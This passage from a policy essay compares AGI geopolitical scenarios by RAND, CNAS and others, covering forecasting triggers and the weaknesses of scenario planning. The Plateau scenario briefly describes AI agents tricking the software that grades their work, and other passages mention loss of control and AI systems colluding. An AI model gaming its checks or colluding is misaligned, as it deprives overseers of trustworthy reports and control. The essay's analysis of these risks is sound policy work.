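|---|---|
| The US government takes direct control of AI development | AI helps attackers more than defenders, for example by finding security flaws faster than it fixes them |
| Rivals fall more than a year behind in building AGI, and years behind in using it | AGI needs scarce chips, and nobody can steal it or find a cheaper method |
| Faster research in biology, materials and manufacturing produces enormous growth | Laboratories and factories can quickly turn AGI's ideas into products |
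| The United States decides which countries may use its AGI | Countries with access cannot pass the technology to rivals |
| The government keeps control at home | AGI follows instructions and does not undermine the state |

If AI helped defenders as much as attackers, the outcome would look more like the "coalition of democracies" scenario, where the United States lets its companies and allies use AGI widely because neither side has an advantage.

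The year-long lead fits poorly with the much shorter lag that Raschka measured for open-weight models. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, but the scenario also depends on those models not being stolen. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the rapid growth, since slow testing and adoption could leave the United States with a large technical lead but little extra income.

### Concentration without AGI

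*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, arranges five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated development is. At the fast end, AI automates AI research and produces autonomous, general-purpose agents. At the slow end, progress levels off and leaves narrower tools for particular uses. Each scenario has two endings. In the paper version (*Advanced AI*, 2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that the axes are not precisely defined and that the scenarios' positions on them are approximate.

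In the Big AI scenario, AI agents transform industries but still need human supervision. A handful of American companies dominate because they control chips, cloud computing, data and access to customers. Developers keep their best models closed because of pressure from investors and fear of legal liability. In one ending, even governments can't challenge these companies, although nobody has built a machine that works reliably without people.

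Another scenario, Plateau, starts with AI running into technical limits. By 2026 developers have used up the good data on the internet, and AI agents learn to trick the software that marks their work. Investors lose interest in giant data centres, while small models spread to phones and laptops. In 2027 a company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt, using five times as much computing power as any earlier public model.

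If the new agent is only slightly better, AI shares crash, but people keep using cheap and widely available tools. In the other ending, the agent can work reliably for long periods, and an open-weight developer matches it within four months. That developer publishes its model with safeguards, but a research group breaks them in December 2027. Criminals then use unrestricted copies to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. In 2028 governments ban the publication of large models, and companies with closed models sell defensive AI to small firms that cannot manage without it.

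The most important assumption is that within months rivals can copy an agent that is highly reliable but falls short of AGI. In this scenario, copying leads to a ban on open models, which leaves customers dependent on a few suppliers, even though copying usually spreads power.

Plateau's opening has not come true, because AI kept improving quickly in 2026, including on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The four-month copying delay was more realistic and matches Epoch AI's May estimate of the average lag for open-weight models.

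### Why AGI might not bring dominance

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concentrates on rivalry between the United States and China. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and divides the competition into four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One is on the verge of it.
3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

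AGI could shift power by increasing economic growth, giving a state more influence over what people around the world read and see, or providing new military capabilities. A large-scale loss of control or AGI's effects on politics could also shift power.

For any of this to happen, a state would have to apply AGI to particular tasks and do them more cheaply than it could by other means. If an AGI designed a better warship in a week, the navy would still need steel, a shipyard and several years to build it. If running the AGI cost more than employing naval architects, even the design would bring little benefit. Sytsma's simulations largely leave out this problem because they assume that AGI replaces human labour perfectly.

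CNAS also questions whether the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but China's AI researchers do not focus on it the way Silicon Valley does. China could therefore gain a great deal from useful, less general AI while American officials watched for a breakthrough that Chinese developers were not seeking.

### If nobody can tell when AGI arrives

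The boundaries between the four phases would be unclear if AGI's emergence were "neither discrete nor observable", as CNAS puts it. Mitre and Predd likewise call the threshold "potentially unknowable" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. A country might then be in the third phase while its rival believed both were still in the first.

If progress is gradual, no single day would give a country a decisive reason to attack or declare victory. Governments would have more time to adapt, but perhaps no clear warning. The Corked Bottle, for example, depends on an accident frightening enough to produce a treaty, and a series of small failures might never have that effect.

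Hidden progress could be more dangerous. In the same scenario, each country looks for indirect signs of cheating, such as unexpected scientific discoveries or unusually fast growth, so an ordinary breakthrough in chemistry could look like evidence of a secret AGI. Pavel and colleagues warn in Mushroom Cloud Computing that beliefs about AGI could cause a conflict regardless of what the technology can do.

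*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of crisis exercises in which participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would require officials to bypass normal procedures.

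*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to explain why such fears are hard to escape. Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. If both countries cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both sabotage each other, each gets 2. If only one sabotages the other, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country therefore scores higher by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 2 points when they could have had 3.

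Now suppose that sabotage by either country makes an AI disaster more likely, which lowers both countries' scores by 2 points. A country then gets 2 points for sabotaging a cooperative rival and 3 for cooperating with it. If the rival is sabotaging, however, cooperation gives −1 and sabotage gives 0. Shared danger can therefore make cooperation stable only if each country believes the other is cooperating, which is harder to believe when neither can observe the other's progress.

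### RAND's triggers for reassessment

Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for. Defence planners work this way when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to make their estimates conditional on policy. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening can't tell whether restricting chips would lower that to 10 per cent or to 19.

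Their two triggers for revising plans that assume AGI is distant are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI doing more than half of AI research. Neither had clearly happened by early December 2026.

Outsiders cannot check whether Google's AI-built operating system counts as a project of several weeks, but METR's measurements suggest that AI is still some way from doing such work reliably. In METR's May results, a Claude Mythos preview completed 3.1-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take about 4.7 doublings. If task length doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in spring, AI would reach 80 hours in about December 2027. For a 50 per cent success rate, the same calculation from METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 gives about April 2027. Sarma and colleagues do not specify a success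 rate, so officials could disagree for months about whether the trigger had been met.

The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads would pass half in about February 2027 if it kept growing as fast as it did between February and August 2026. But leading work under supervision may not be the same as automating it, and the figure covers only one company.

Sarma and colleagues also list five kinds of evidence to monitor. One is spending on training, which was $100 million to $1 billion for the largest runs in early 2026. The table compares their assessment of the other four with later evidence.

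| Evidence | RAND's assessment, early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Well below experts on FrontierMath | 97.6% on its hardest tier |
| AI research | AI makes researchers more productive, but people set the direction | Claude leads an estimated 26% of Anthropic's work |
| Economic effects | Not yet visible in national statistics | Still no large effect on output or employment |
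| Dangerous abilities | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations | A Claude Mythos preview finds thousands of serious software vulnerabilities |

The reasoning assessment went out of date within months, which supports Sarma and colleagues' warning that annual reviews may be too slow. They nevertheless advise against tying automatic responses to the indicators. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. People also dispute what each milestone means when it arrives, so even if a trigger can force a meeting, officials still have to decide what to do.

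Some preparations have to begin before any trigger. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance can take years to set up, so a government that waited for mass layoffs would act too late. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend measures that would help the United States avoid disaster whichever course AGI takes, such as making its AI systems more resilient. Their strategy does not require the country to win the AGI race or slow it down.

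### Weaknesses of scenario planning

Adding conditions to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely, so a detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. If each of the five assumptions in The New '90s had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, there would be only a 17 per cent chance that all five were true. Listing eight futures in a table can also make them look equally likely, although Pavel and colleagues deliberately included unlikely ones.

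They defend scenarios on the grounds that planners also make the opposite mistake, which the economist Thomas Schelling described as "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Scenarios can correct that habit, as long as officials do not use them to estimate probabilities.

Most of these sets also omit a world in which AGI proves too difficult to build. CNAS stipulates that AGI is imminent or already exists. RAND's two halted futures involve a treaty and a threat of war, so the technology stops for political rather than technical reasons. Sarma and colleagues consider a long stagnation possible but do not develop a scenario for it. Plateau is the main exception, though AI also remains limited and uneven in some of the eight possible worlds described in the essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

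Leaving out scenarios in which AI progress stalls hides the harm that preparing for the wrong future could do. Strict licensing might be worthwhile if AGI were near, but Sarma and colleagues warn that if it were not, the rules could strengthen a few large developers at the expense of small ones. Progress in 2026 makes an immediate stall look unlikely, but a later one is still possible.

The sets are not independent of one another either. The Centre for Future Generations drew on earlier scenario work by RAND, and Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027* when describing how AI systems might collude. Several sets feature a race between the United States and China, which may be partly because their writers read the same work.

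Race scenarios may also encourage racing. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies began treating it as a schedule because each expected its rivals to keep pace. Governments could respond to a predicted AGI race in the same way. The Dispatch (2025) describes proposals ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military action to prevent anyone from building AGI. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, but also calls for diplomatic channels between the two countries.

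No study cited here measures whether reading such scenarios makes officials more aggressive. The RAND exercises found a link between aggressive advice and belief in a first-mover advantage, but participants may have already held that belief. The choice of scenario could still matter, because an official who reads only The New '90s may conclude that the United States should tighten its chip controls. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, those controls are one of the reasons China might threaten to take Taiwan by force.
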